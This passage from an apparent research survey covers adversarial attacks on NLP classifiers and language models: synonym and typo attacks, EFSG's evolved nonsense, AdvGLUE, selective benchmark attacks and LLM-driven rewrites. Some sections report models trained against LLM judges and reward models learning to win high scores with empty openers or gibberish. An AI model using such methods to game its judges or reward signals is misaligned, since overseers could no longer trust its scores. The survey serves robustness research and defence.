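The generator takes 0.014 seconds per text, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger, a 2019 attack that misspells some words and replaces others with synonyms. A million texts would take about four hours instead of fourteen. Training the generator for Rotten Tomatoes takes an hour, so it saves time overall only after about 100,000 texts.

The generator can also start from a source text by encoding it instead of drawing z at random. This attack succeeded on 87.1% of Rotten Tomatoes sentences and 92.8% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than TextBugger (85.1% and 90.5%). The comparison did not limit how far the output could depart from the source. In one IMDB example, "read the novel" became "love the book".

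To measure variety, Ren and colleagues generated a million texts and compared their four-word sequences. On average, fewer than 18% of the sequences in a generated text also appeared in the training data, so the generator was not simply copying reviews. But nonsense also contains new sequences, and the paper doesn't report the same figure for human reviews outside the training data.

More than 70% of the texts were "unique", meaning that no other generated text shared 80% or more of their sequences. This is a low bar for short texts. A 20-word review has 17 four-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle alters four of them, leaving only 76% shared. Two reviews that differ by a single word could therefore both count as unique, even though the generator was supposed to improve on this kind of substitution.

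### Retraining on generated reviews

Ren and colleagues also used the generated texts to defend classifiers. They added 4,000 to the Rotten Tomatoes training data and 8,000 to the IMDB data, then tested the retrained classifiers on new texts from the same generator. Accuracy on adversarial texts rose from 0% to between 94% and 97%, while accuracy on real reviews stayed at about 71% and 81%.

A classifier that gets 95% of generated reviews right but only 71% of real ones has probably learned patterns specific to this generator and not much about sentiment. The labels are further evidence of this. If readers agree with only 75% of the chosen classes, a classifier that matches 95% of them must disagree with readers on at least 20% of the texts. The result also weakens the claim that the generated reviews are varied. When retraining on the genetic attack's output failed to help, Alzantot and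 colleagues took this as a sign that its texts were diverse, and by that reasoning the generated reviews are quite uniform.

The test did not include a new generator trained against the retrained classifier. For images, *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) found that adversarial training quickly stopped Song and colleagues' attack, which uses a fixed generator, but failed against an attack that trains its generator against the target. An attacker with white-box access to the retrained text classifier could likewise train a new generator against it, which would take another one to three hours.

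Ren and colleagues compared equal numbers of texts generated with and without sources, up to 5,400, and both kinds raised accuracy on held-out adversarial texts to about 90%. Working without sources let them use a small φ and discard the many failures, which gives slightly more fluent texts. They did not retrain on hundreds of thousands of texts, where the supply of sources would run out, so the experiments don't establish that scale itself helps a defender.

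*ToxiGen* offers better evidence that generated text can improve a classifier on human writing. Fine-tuning on its statements raised HateBERT's scores on three human-written datasets from 0.47–0.60 to 0.66–0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gain doesn't seem to depend on attacking the classifier. In equal amounts, the steered statements did better than the unsteered ones on one dataset and worse on the other two. Combining them gave the best results, but also doubled the amount of data.

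## EFSG: evolving nonsense sentences that BERT accepts

A generated review counts as adversarial only if readers find the intended opinion in it. Di Giovanni and Brambilla (2020) avoided this requirement with *EFSG* (Evolutionary Fooling Sentences Generator), which generates strings of words that should mean nothing. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa on CoLA, where the goal is for the model to confidently accept the string as good English, and on MRPC, where the goal is for the model to accept it as a paraphrase of a news sentence.

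Di Giovanni and Brambilla name a 2014 paper on images, rather than any problem with word substitution, as their inspiration for EFSG. They wanted to know whether BERT and its relatives share a weakness of older image classifiers. They list the genetic attack, TextFooler and other substitution attacks as related work, but don't object to what those attacks do to meaning or grammar.

### Fooling images

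In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images to score highly on a classifier. Their program changed an image at random, ran the classifier on it, and kept the new image if it scored higher for some class than any earlier one. They tested this on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Within 50 generations, every run produced images for all ten digits that the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, but the images looked like static to a person.

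A network trained on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object was harder to fool. When the program changed pixels independently, the median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. When it evolved small networks that draw regular patterns, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Many of these images contained a typical feature of their class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball".

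Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a classifier learns where the boundary between classes lies rather than what each class looks like. Suppose a classifier computes a score s = 2a − 3 from one feature, a, and turns it into a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If real members of the class have values of a between 2 and 3, the classifier gives them probabilities of 73% to 95%. An input with a = 8 resembles none of them, but it is so far from the boundary that its score is 13 and its probability is 99.9998%. A model that also estimated how likely an input is to occur could lower its confidence in such cases. For text, perplexity provides a rough estimate of that likelihood.

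### Breeding a sentence from random words

EFSG needs only the target model's score, between 0 and 1, for the positive class ("acceptable" or "paraphrase"). It works as follows:

1. It draws a fixed number of words at random from the task's training set, where common words are more likely to come up. Sentences have nine words for CoLA and 12 in the main MRPC experiments, with no punctuation.
2. It makes 5,000 copies of this string and replaces one random word in each with another random draw.
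3. It runs the target model on all 5,000.
4. It creates the next generation by choosing parents according to their scores and combining them, as the genetic attack does, then changes one random word in each child.
5. It repeats the third and fourth steps for 125 generations on CoLA or 250 on MRPC.

On MRPC, EFSG pairs a fixed real sentence with one that it evolves. In most of the experiments, the fixed sentence is "The largest gains were seen in prices, new orders, inventories and exports".

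The main difference from the attack by Alzantot and colleagues is that EFSG drops every rule that tied the text to a source.

| | Genetic attack (2018) | EFSG |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A real text that the model labels correctly | A string of random words |
| Mutation | A near-synonym that fits the context, the best of four tries | Any word from the training set, untested |
| Limit on changes | 20% or 25% of the words | None |
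| Fitness | Probability of the chosen wrong class | Probability of the positive class |
| Population | 60 | 5,000 |
| Best text so far | Passes unchanged to the next generation | Can disappear |
| Stopping rule | First text with the wrong label, or 20 generations | A fixed number of generations |
| Correct label | Taken from the source, with 100 reviews checked by volunteers | Assumed to be negative, because the words are random |

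Without these rules, the search can use any word in the vocabulary, but it needs far more queries. A CoLA run makes about 625,000 and an MRPC run about 1.25 million, while the genetic attack stops after about 6,000 if it hasn't succeeded. Selection also weakens as the sentences improve. A sentence that scores 0.10 is five times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.02, but a sentence that scores 0.98 is only 9% more likely than one that scores 0.90.

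Crossover was essential. Without it, the average score stopped rising after about 20 generations on CoLA and 110 on MRPC. A large population also mattered, since small ones produced few sentences with very high scores. Sentence length made little difference on CoLA. On MRPC, longer sentences had higher average scores but were no more likely to fool the model with high confidence.

### What BERT accepted

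Di Giovanni and Brambilla wanted errors that the model makes with high confidence, so they counted a sentence as fooling only if it scored above a threshold much higher than the usual 0.5. The threshold was the score that 75% of the positive training examples exceed, which was 0.975 for CoLA and 0.9775 for MRPC.

BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, gave a score of 0.990 to the CoLA output "resigned luscious students sang the phrase sick taste alex". All three outputs that the paper prints for this model contain either "students sang the phrase" or "students loved the phrase", a grammatical clause with nonsense on either side. Like the stitching on the baseball, the clause may be a typical feature of the class that raises the score by itself. This can't explain every case, because the outputs for BERT-large are mostly names and nouns, and one has "john" three times in a row.

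All three printed MRPC outputs contain "new", "imported", "ordered" and a form of "see", and they begin with "more results" where the fixed sentence has "largest gains". The search found rough counterparts for much of the fixed sentence's vocabulary but did not put them in a sensible order.

Paraphrase classifiers depend surprisingly little on word order. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took examples that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had classified correctly and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. On MRPC, 83.9% of the predictions stayed the same. Half of the test pairs were paraphrases, so even if every "not a paraphrase" prediction stayed the same, the models must still have accepted at least 68% of the shuffled paraphrases.

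On CoLA, the models classified nearly all the shuffled sentences as unacceptable. Accuracy fell to 50.7% because about half the test sentences were labeled acceptable. BERT therefore detects ordinary word salad when its task is to judge grammar, and EFSG's CoLA sentences are exceptions that took a long search to find.

### Trying the sentences on other models

Di Giovanni and Brambilla ran EFSG five times against BERT-base on each task and tested the resulting sentences on other models. The table gives the share of sentences that each model misclassified, that is, scored above 0.5.

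| Model | CoLA | MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| Four other fine-tunings of BERT-base | about 99% | 97% |
| BERT-large | 84% | 77% |
| RoBERTa (base size) | 48% | 46% |

Far fewer sentences met the stricter threshold. In the other fine-tunings of BERT-base, about 40% of the CoLA sentences and 60% of the MRPC sentences scored high enough to count as fooling. The two measures can rank models differently. BERT-large misclassified fewer of the CoLA sentences than BERT-base did, but in almost every set it scored more of them above the threshold.

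Di Giovanni and Brambilla conclude that the weak spots don't depend on fine-tuning. That is reasonable for BERT-base, where all the copies start from the same pre-trained network. RoBERTa has the same architecture but different pre-training, and about half of the sentences failed against it because they had evolved to fool BERT. RoBERTa is still no harder to fool on CoLA. When EFSG attacked it directly, the average score rose higher than for any of the BERT models, and the printed outputs all scored above 0.999.

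The MRPC figures all come from one fixed sentence, and a broader experiment gave different results. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) attacked 1,000 MRPC pairs with white-box access. Their method resembles GBDA but has no source text to preserve. They also banned the content words of the target sentence and at least 500 other words that the model scored as similar to it.

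BERT accepted 97.8% of these strings as paraphrases, but only 64.5% also fooled a second copy of BERT, and none fooled RoBERTa. EFSG could use related words, which probably influence any paraphrase classifier, while Song and colleagues had to rely more on the peculiarities of one model. The choice of fixed sentence could also explain some of the difference.

### Where the search failed

EFSG often failed to find fooling sentences on MRPC. Di Giovanni and Brambilla tried six more fixed sentences, and for three of them the search produced no string that BERT-base accepted as a paraphrase. Direct attacks on BERT-large and RoBERTa with the original fixed sentence also failed. Di Giovanni and Brambilla leave open whether more generations or a better algorithm would have helped.

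These failures are poor evidence that the models are robust. Song and colleagues succeeded on nearly every MRPC pair with a more restricted vocabulary, although they used gradients and counted any score above 0.5 as a success. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) fooled RoBERTa with a much simpler method, replacing one sentence of each MRPC pair with the single word from the other sentence that most influenced the model's prediction. RoBERTa classified every resulting pair as a paraphrase. EFSG could not have found this weakness, because it keeps the evolving sentence the same length as the fixed one.

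### Teaching a model to reject nonsense

Di Giovanni and Brambilla also collected the fooling sentences from each run, added them to the training data as negative examples and fine-tuned BERT-base again. Accuracy on the original test data did not fall. The retrained models misclassified 46% of the CoLA sentences and 45% of the MRPC sentences from runs they had not trained on. None of the MRPC sentences still scored above the threshold.

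A new attack on the retrained models was as effective as before on CoLA. On MRPC it found no sentences that fooled them, but it used the same fixed sentence as the retraining data, where every pair containing that sentence was labeled "not a paraphrase". A model could learn to reject any such pair. Di Giovanni and Brambilla suspected this and tested the retrained models on other fixed sentences, where retraining helped less.

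Retraining had mixed results for images too. Nguyen and colleagues put the fooling images into a class of their own and trained new networks to recognise it. After 15 rounds, they could still make images that the digit classifier mislabelled with 99.99% confidence. For the photograph classifier, one round lowered the median confidence in new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. That network had partly learned to detect the drawing method, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn the same way into the new class.

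Gupta and colleagues tried the same remedy for text, giving RoBERTa an extra label, "invalid", and training it on meaningless inputs. On MRPC the model then identified 99.8% of such inputs, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell only from 89.5% to 88.7%. An ordinary model was confident about most of the meaningless inputs, so rejecting low-confidence inputs caught only 36.8% of them. Training and testing used the same simple methods to produce nonsense, such as sorting the words alphabetically. An evolutionary search against the retrained model would have been a harder test, given how quickly EFSG got past its own defence on CoLA.

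### Is it really nonsense?

Di Giovanni and Brambilla argue that EFSG's random mutation and crossover will produce random collections of words, and that grammatical sentences should be rare. They print a few samples as confirmation, but no human readers judged the output.

This argument does not account for selection. On CoLA, the sentences that reproduce most are those that a grammar classifier rates as most grammatical. If that classifier were perfect, the same procedure would produce grammatical English, so the assumption that the evolved sentences are ungrammatical becomes less safe as the target model improves. The printed samples are plainly ungrammatical, but the paper shows only about three for each experiment. If any of the rest are acceptable, the classifier's correct predictions on them would be counted as errors.

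Crowdworkers could easily have checked whether EFSG's sentences were nonsense. Gupta and colleagues had three people judge each of 900 sentences meant to be meaningless. The majority called about 94% of the shuffled sentences incomprehensible, but only 80% of those written by a crude translation program that had learned common phrases. The majority also rejected 8% of the untouched originals. Randomly ordering words therefore produces nonsense fairly reliably. A process that favours plausible phrases does so less reliably, and EFSG's selection step favours whatever BERT rates as plausible.

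Readers can also make sense of more than researchers expect. According to *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026), datasets of supposedly deviant sentences contain little pure nonsense, and many of their sentences make sense even without context. Those datasets mostly test odd meanings rather than broken grammar, so the finding applies only loosely to strings like EFSG's.

If the outputs are nonsense, CoLA and MRPC suit the experiment because both have a correct answer for it. A jumble of words is unacceptable English and does not paraphrase a news report. Di Giovanni and Brambilla say that EFSG works for any binary task, but a film review made of random words is neither positive nor negative. A sentiment classifier that must choose one can't answer correctly, and the most one can expect is that it won't be confident.

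### Confidence far from the training data

Before EFSG, researchers had shown with human checks that models are often confident about meaningless text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) started with real sentences and deleted the least important words for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They reduced one question about a passage, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%.

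In SNLI, the second sentence of a pair shrank to an average of 1.5 words. People recognised entailment 28% of the time with the shortened pairs, compared with 76% with the full ones. The drop was smaller for contradiction, from 76% to 61%, so some of the remaining words still carried information. Feng and colleagues then trained the model to be uncertain about the shortened inputs. This didn't reduce its accuracy, but the deletions still cut sentences to 2.2 words on average.

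RoBERTa behaved much like these older models in the tests by Gupta and colleagues. Its average confidence was 97.8% on meaningless MRPC inputs and 98.4% on real ones. On MNLI, sorting the words of the second sentence alphabetically left 79% of the predictions unchanged. Standard methods for making a model's confidence match its accuracy hardly improved these results.

An error on nonsense input shows that a model can give a high score to text unlike anything it has learned from. It is little evidence of how often the model misjudges sentences that people actually write, which careful synonym swaps or paraphrases can help measure. Crude nonsense is also easy to filter out. Song and colleagues set a perplexity limit that removed 90% of their MRPC strings and practically no real sentences. When they used a language model to write more natural strings, the attack still succeeded on 98.6% of the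 pairs, and removing 90% of these strings would also have removed 94.9% of the real data.

A classifier's acceptance of nonsense matters most when a program optimises text for the classifier's score and no person reads the result. Roth and colleagues, for example, trained a rewriter that was rewarded only if a grammar classifier accepted the paraphrase. EFSG shows that this type of classifier can accept strings that are not English sentences.

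The same problem has since appeared in the training of large language models, without anyone intending an attack. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) were training a model using a second language model as a judge, which compared each answer with a reference solution. Training collapsed when the model began to write only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

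Zhao and colleagues then tested ten empty answers, including a blank space and a colon, on a range of judges. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66.2% of the time on average and GPT-4o 10.4%, while OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%. Adding 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to a smaller judge's training data reduced its acceptance rate on these questions to zero. The test answers did not appear in that data, so the judge had learned to reject more than the specific examples it was trained on.

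The closest successor to EFSG is an attack on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) also needed only the score and had no source text. A language model wrote an answer, and a fixed random table turned it into gibberish by replacing each word piece with another. The reward model scored the gibberish, and reinforcement learning made the language model more likely to write answers whose gibberish versions scored well.

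The target was a reward model that ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. It gave GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts an average score of 17.5. Before training, the scrambled answers averaged −18.2. Random word pieces averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answers. After training, the gibberish averaged 43.8, and all 800 samples outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. As with CoLA, the model gave ordinary nonsense low scores, and only a search guided by those scores found the strings it overrated.

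High scores could also depend on the entire string. One version of the attack produced gibberish by decoding one model's word-piece numbers with another model's vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues scored shortened versions of these answers. The first 1,792 word pieces averaged about 7, well below GPT-5's answers. Adding the last 256 raised the average to more than 30.

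## Adversarial GLUE: word-level and sentence-level attacks on one benchmark

Most designers of these attacks chose their own datasets, target models and constraints, so their results can't show whether swapping words or rewriting sentences is the stronger approach. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied both kinds of attack to the same GLUE tasks and had people check much of the output. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, has 4,978 test items from 14 attack methods.

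AdvGLUE covers five of GLUE's nine tasks: SST-2, MNLI, QQP (whether two Quora questions mean the same thing), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) and RTE (whether one text entails another). Wang and colleagues left out CoLA because they saw no well-defined automatic attack for it, although EFSG had attacked it a year earlier. The source texts came from GLUE's public development sets.

| Type | Methods | Test items |
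|---|---|---|
| Word-level | TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO, TextBugger, CompAttack | 2,546 |
| Sentence-level: rewriting | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | 672 |
| Sentence-level: distraction | StressTest, CheckList | 1,013 |
| Human-written | ANLI, AdvSQuAD, and other parts of StressTest and CheckList | 747 |

Adversarial GLUE's word-level category includes typos as well as word substitutions. TextBugger, which supplied over a third of the category's items, makes only typos here, such as "hu ge" for "huge". CompAttack is a white-box attack that mixes typos with substitutions.

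SCPN, a paraphrase network by Iyyer and colleagues, rewrites whole sentences, and AdvFever rewrites them with 23 fixed templates. T3 uses white-box access to adjust the vector that represents a whole sentence, then turns the vector back into words. In one printed example, this only changed "has" to "had". Most sentence-level items add text instead of rewriting the sentence. StressTest appends phrases such as "and true is true", and CheckList adds random links and usernames.

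The human-written items test harder reasoning. For ANLI, people wrote sentence pairs to fool a model, researchers retrained the model on those pairs, and people then tried to fool the new version. AdvSQuAD adapts Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. The remaining items come from templates that test arithmetic, negation and the order of events. For example, "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying" tests the order of events.

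### What the filters removed

The automatic attacks needed models to work against. Wang and colleagues used three surrogates: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Texts from the word-level and rewriting attacks then had to pass four filters:

1. A text made against one surrogate must also fool the other two.
2. A word-level attack may change at most 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, only the texts closest to their sources remain, according to BERTScore, which compares word vectors that depend on context.
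3. Of five crowdworkers who label the text, at least four must agree.
4. The majority must choose the source's label.

This table averages the results over the five tasks. The success rates are for the three surrogates. The last column, calculated from the losses at each stage, gives the share of texts that passed the last two filters, out of those that reached the crowdworkers.

| Attack | Success before filtering | Success after filtering | Successful texts discarded | Passed by crowdworkers |
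|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 77% | 7.9% | 90% | 64% |
| CompAttack | 58% | 4.2% | 92% | 33% |
| TextFooler | 70% | 4.7% | 94% | 31% |
| SememePSO | 72% | 4.7% | 94% | 29% |
| BERT-Attack | 56% | 3.1% | 94% | 28% |
| T3 | 85% | 6.0% | 93% | not reported |
| SCPN | 71% | 5.5% | 93% | not reported |
| AdvFever | 2% | 0.6% | 82% | not reported |

According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the adversarial texts changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The stage-by-stage figures for word-level attacks don't support this. Of every 100 successful adversarial texts on MNLI, 41 failed to fool at least one of the three surrogate models, 39 changed too many words, nine left the crowdworkers divided, five received a different label and six survived. A text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may be valid, but it was removed before any crowdworker saw it.

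Crowdworkers rejected between 53% and 71% of the word-level texts they saw, depending on the task. This is still a high rate, but the test is strict. Individual workers labelled only 80% of ordinary MNLI pairs correctly. If their mistakes were independent, about a quarter of unaltered pairs would fail too.

Some wrong labels also remained in AdvGLUE. One QQP item originally paired "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" with the same question about the age of 24, and the correct label was "not equivalent". SCPN rewrote the first question as "You can learn MMA at 24?". The surrogate models' predictions changed to "equivalent", which is now correct, but AdvGLUE counts it as an error.

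### Scores by type of attack

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on the ordinary GLUE training data and tested them on AdvGLUE. The last four columns show averages of the accuracies reported for each kind of attack. ELECTRA and DeBERTa are later models related to BERT but pre-trained differently.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Word-level | Rewriting | Distraction | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
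| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 39.8 | 44.9 | 24.2 | 15.9 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 33.3 | 34.5 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.0 | 50.5 | 41.9 | 29.5 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 42.2 | 40.5 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 67.5 | 63.8 | 49.1 | 39.0 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 67.2 | 57.4 | 47.2 | 43.6 |

Rewritten sentences were harder than word-level changes for every model except BERT, by 2 to 12 percentage points, and distractions were harder still. Human-written items were the hardest for every model except ELECTRA, but they have no unaltered versions for comparison. For example, one item asks what follows about cleaning time if Anne works twice as fast, and a model that gets it wrong may just be bad at arithmetic.

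### How the surrogates bias the comparison

A benchmark made from one model's errors makes that model look worse than other models. Suppose models A and B each misclassify 300 of 1,000 altered texts, including 150 that both misclassify. If the benchmark keeps only the 300 texts that A misclassified, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although they are equally robust.

The three surrogates likewise score 0% on every text that passed the first filter. The BERT and RoBERTa models in the table are new fine-tunings, but they share much of their pre-training with the surrogates, which helps explain why BERT scored below random guessing on all five tasks. T5 and DeBERTa may lead partly because they do not resemble the surrogates.

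Wang and colleagues reply that ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate, scored even lower than RoBERTa. This is good evidence that some weaknesses are shared, but ELECTRA scored lower only on MNLI and RTE. It matched RoBERTa on SST-2 and beat it on QNLI and QQP.

Wang and colleagues did not filter the distractions or human-written items because they already considered these valid, so the transfer filter didn't cause the low scores on them. They applied that filter to word-level and rewritten texts, so accuracy on the texts they kept doesn't show how often each attack works.

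Success after filtering is a better guide to how productive each attack was. SCPN and T3 produced valid texts that fooled all the surrogates for 5.5% and 6.0% of the sources, compared with 3.1% to 4.7% for the three synonym attacks. Rewriting sentences was therefore slightly more productive than substituting synonyms, and introducing typos was more productive than either.

### GPT-4 and AdvGLUE++

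Researchers can test large language models on the benchmark without fine-tuning them on GLUE. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 78.4% for GPT-4 and 67.4% for GPT-3.5 on the AdvGLUE test set, each with its best prompt. The top fine-tuned model on the public leaderboard scored 65.8%. Warning the models about typos and synonym substitutions made little difference.

GPT-4 misclassified 19.8% of word-level texts, 31.6% of sentence-level texts and 19.6% of human-written ones. GPT-3.5 misclassified 27.5% of word-level texts and just over 40% of each of the other two types. Neither model was used as a surrogate to create the attacks, so these results are stronger evidence than the BERT scores that sentence-level changes are harder for models to handle. *DecodingTrust* calls these error rates attack success rates, but they include mistakes the models would have made anyway. GPT-4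 misclassified about 12% of the unaltered texts.

Some of GPT-3.5's errors were also reasonable responses. It often replied that a sentence was jumbled or unclear instead of choosing a label, and with one prompt nearly 10% of its answers were not among the options.

To create a harder test, the researchers built AdvGLUE++ by running AdvGLUE's five word-level attacks against the open chatbots Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. GPT-4's accuracy fell to between 55.6% and 63.3%, depending on which chatbot the attacks had targeted. Unlike AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++ has no sentence-level attacks, so it can't be used to compare the two types.

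AdvGLUE++'s labels also look less reliable than AdvGLUE's. GPT-4 scored 92.2% on AdvGLUE's QQP items but only 23.1% on QQP texts generated to attack Alpaca, where guessing would give about 50%. The substitutions may well have changed the correct answers, since a much stronger model so consistently gives the opposite ones, though GPT-4 may also share Alpaca's weaknesses. The account of how AdvGLUE++ was made does not include any filtering by human readers.

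### Scores from 2025

Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025), in *aiXamine*, tested newer models on both benchmarks. The table averages their accuracies over the five tasks.

| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 76.8% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.6% | 55.8% |
| Grok 3 | 74.8% | 55.2% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29.4% | 16.2% |
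| Qwen2.5 14B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 10.1% | 5.7% |

These models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, and their scores are not comparable with GPT-4's in 2023. Deniz and colleagues used 576 AdvGLUE items, and the scores match the sizes of the small public development set, not the hidden test set.

The lowest scores probably have little to do with the attacks. The last model in the table got none of the SST-2 items right, although random guessing between the two possible answers would get about half right. Its replies most likely weren't in the required format. Deniz and colleagues suggest that training on another model's reasoning reduces robustness, but without scores on the unaltered texts, this explanation can't be distinguished from formatting failures.

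Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, measure robustness by the drop in accuracy from GLUE to AdvGLUE++. They found that compressing Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models, by approximating large weight matrices with smaller ones, generally improved robustness. However, the drop can also shrink because a compressed model does worse on ordinary text.

A model's stated confidence is a poor indicator that a text has been altered. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that stated confidence was at most 5% lower on AdvGLUE's version of SST-2 than on the original sentences.

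### Attacks that lower only one model's score

An attacker could deliberately introduce the kind of bias that the choice of surrogates caused by accident in AdvGLUE. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tried to alter test questions so that one chosen model would fail while the others still answered correctly. They used 285 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and three open models of similar size.

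BAE and DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, both used the models' probabilities for the four answers. With the standard constraints, BAE lowered the accuracy of its target, Qwen2 7B, from 74% to 52%. The altered questions also lowered the accuracy of the other two models, but by less. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 69% to 60%, which left it ahead of Qwen2.

Dubrovsky and colleagues then added a constraint that accepts an edit only if the target model misclassifies the edited text and the other models classify it correctly. With Mistral 7B as the target, BAE lowered its accuracy from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2 stayed at 74% and Llama rose from 69% to 71%. In another test, Qwen2 7B fell from 74% to 58%, while Qwen2 1.5B rose from 58% to 62%.

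Paraphrasing can also target a single model. A language model rewrote the questions and was then trained to prefer rewrites that fooled only Qwen2.5 7B. After three rounds, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy had dropped from 81% to 71%, while the other two models' accuracy changed by a few points. Before this training, the rewrites had lowered all three models' accuracy by 4 to 6 points.

The experiments show that selective attacks are possible, but not how well they work in general. Several results with the added constraint cover only college chemistry questions. The paper gives two accuracies for Qwen2 7B under the same standard BAE attack, 52% and 69%. Automatic checks were supposed to preserve the questions' meaning, but when Hauser and colleagues asked people to judge the replacements made by four attacks, BAE did worst.

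### Old test items in training data

Language models may have seen the source texts and their labels during training, because GLUE's development sets have been public since 2018 and AdvGLUE's since 2021. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) cites a 2021 finding that between 2% and over 50% of the test items in various GLUE tasks appeared word for word in C4, a large web-text collection used for pre-training. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) cites evidence that ChatGPT could reproduce parts of popular language benchmarks.

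*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which training on masked or otherwise altered test items raised scores almost as much as training on clean data. Training on the original GLUE items might likewise help a model with AdvGLUE's altered versions. Hiding the AdvGLUE test set prevents direct copying, but it wouldn't prevent this indirect advantage.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) shows how hard it is to prove that memorisation is responsible. It removed all nouns from the inputs and measured how much of the models' above-chance accuracy remained. For example, a three-way classifier that drops from 83% to 58% keeps half of its 50-point lead over guessing. Open-weight language models kept 47% to 70% of their lead on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. They may remember MNLI, or its remaining words may be enough to predict the answer. RoBERTa showed the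 same contrast, keeping 72% on MNLI and 24% on ANLI.

Memorisation would also hide AdvGLUE's labelling errors. A model that had memorised "not equivalent" for the original pair of MMA questions would be marked correct for repeating that label on the altered pair, even though both questions are now about the age of 24.

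## Adversarial rewrites written by large language models

Roth and colleagues trained a rewriter, but an attacker with access to a large language model can prompt it to rephrase a text instead. The result is usually fluent, but whether the source text's label still fits is less certain. Several recent attacks use a language model, either the same one or another, to decide this.

### Asking a model for synonyms

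In 2023, *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* introduced LLM-Attack, which still replaces one word at a time. It ranks the words much as TextFooler does, then prompts the language model ChatGLM for 15 synonyms that suit the sentence. It does not replace names or pronouns, and it keeps the kinds of constraint used in earlier attacks, including a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.9. The table gives success rates against BERT.

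| Attack | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original constraints | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, LLM-Attack's constraints | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| BAE, original constraints | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| BAE, LLM-Attack's constraints | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

Under equal constraints, LLM-Attack, which uses suggestions from ChatGLM, fooled BERT more often than BAE but less often than TextFooler. Two human evaluators gave the correct label to 89.1% of LLM-Attack's texts, compared with 78.3% of TextFooler's under the same constraints and 90.2% of unaltered texts. They suspected that a computer had altered 13.0% of LLM-Attack's texts and 56.5% of TextFooler's. These percentages are all consistent with 92 judgements per attack, or only 46 texts each if both evaluators judged every text. Multiplying each attack's success rate by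 the share of its texts that evaluators labelled correctly still puts TextFooler ahead on IMDB, by roughly 60% to 48%.

GPT-4 also compared the finished texts for grammar, meaning and signs of alteration. Like the human evaluators, it chose LLM-Attack's version more than half the time, though the chosen version could still sound unnatural. In one example, LLM-Attack changed "rewarded with some fine acting" to "advantaged with some fine acting", which GPT-4 and the human evaluators both preferred to TextFooler's "recompense with some wondrous acting" and BAE's "rewarded with some bad acting".

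### One model in several roles

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, left the whole attack to language models. Their main pipeline, Dynamic Deceptor, needs only the target model's label. It uses one language model in four roles, each with its own instructions:

1. A reasoning model explains why the text might have received its label.
2. A "red" model turns the explanation into rewriting instructions for that text.
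3. An attacking model writes the new version.
4. A similarity checker compares it with the source and gives a score from 1 to 10.

The attack succeeds if the target's label changes and the similarity score is at least 7 with GPT-4o as the checker, or at least 6 with Llama 3 70B. Otherwise, the red model receives the results and revises its instructions, for up to eight rounds. The explanation replaces the word ranking used in older attacks, but it is generated by a model and may not identify what caused the prediction.

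The second pipeline, Static Deceptor, drops the first two roles. The attacking model gets fixed instructions and, after each round, feedback on whether its rewrite failed to change the classifier's label or was not similar enough to the original text. This costs about 1.5 cents per text with GPT-4o, compared with 7 cents for the full pipeline.

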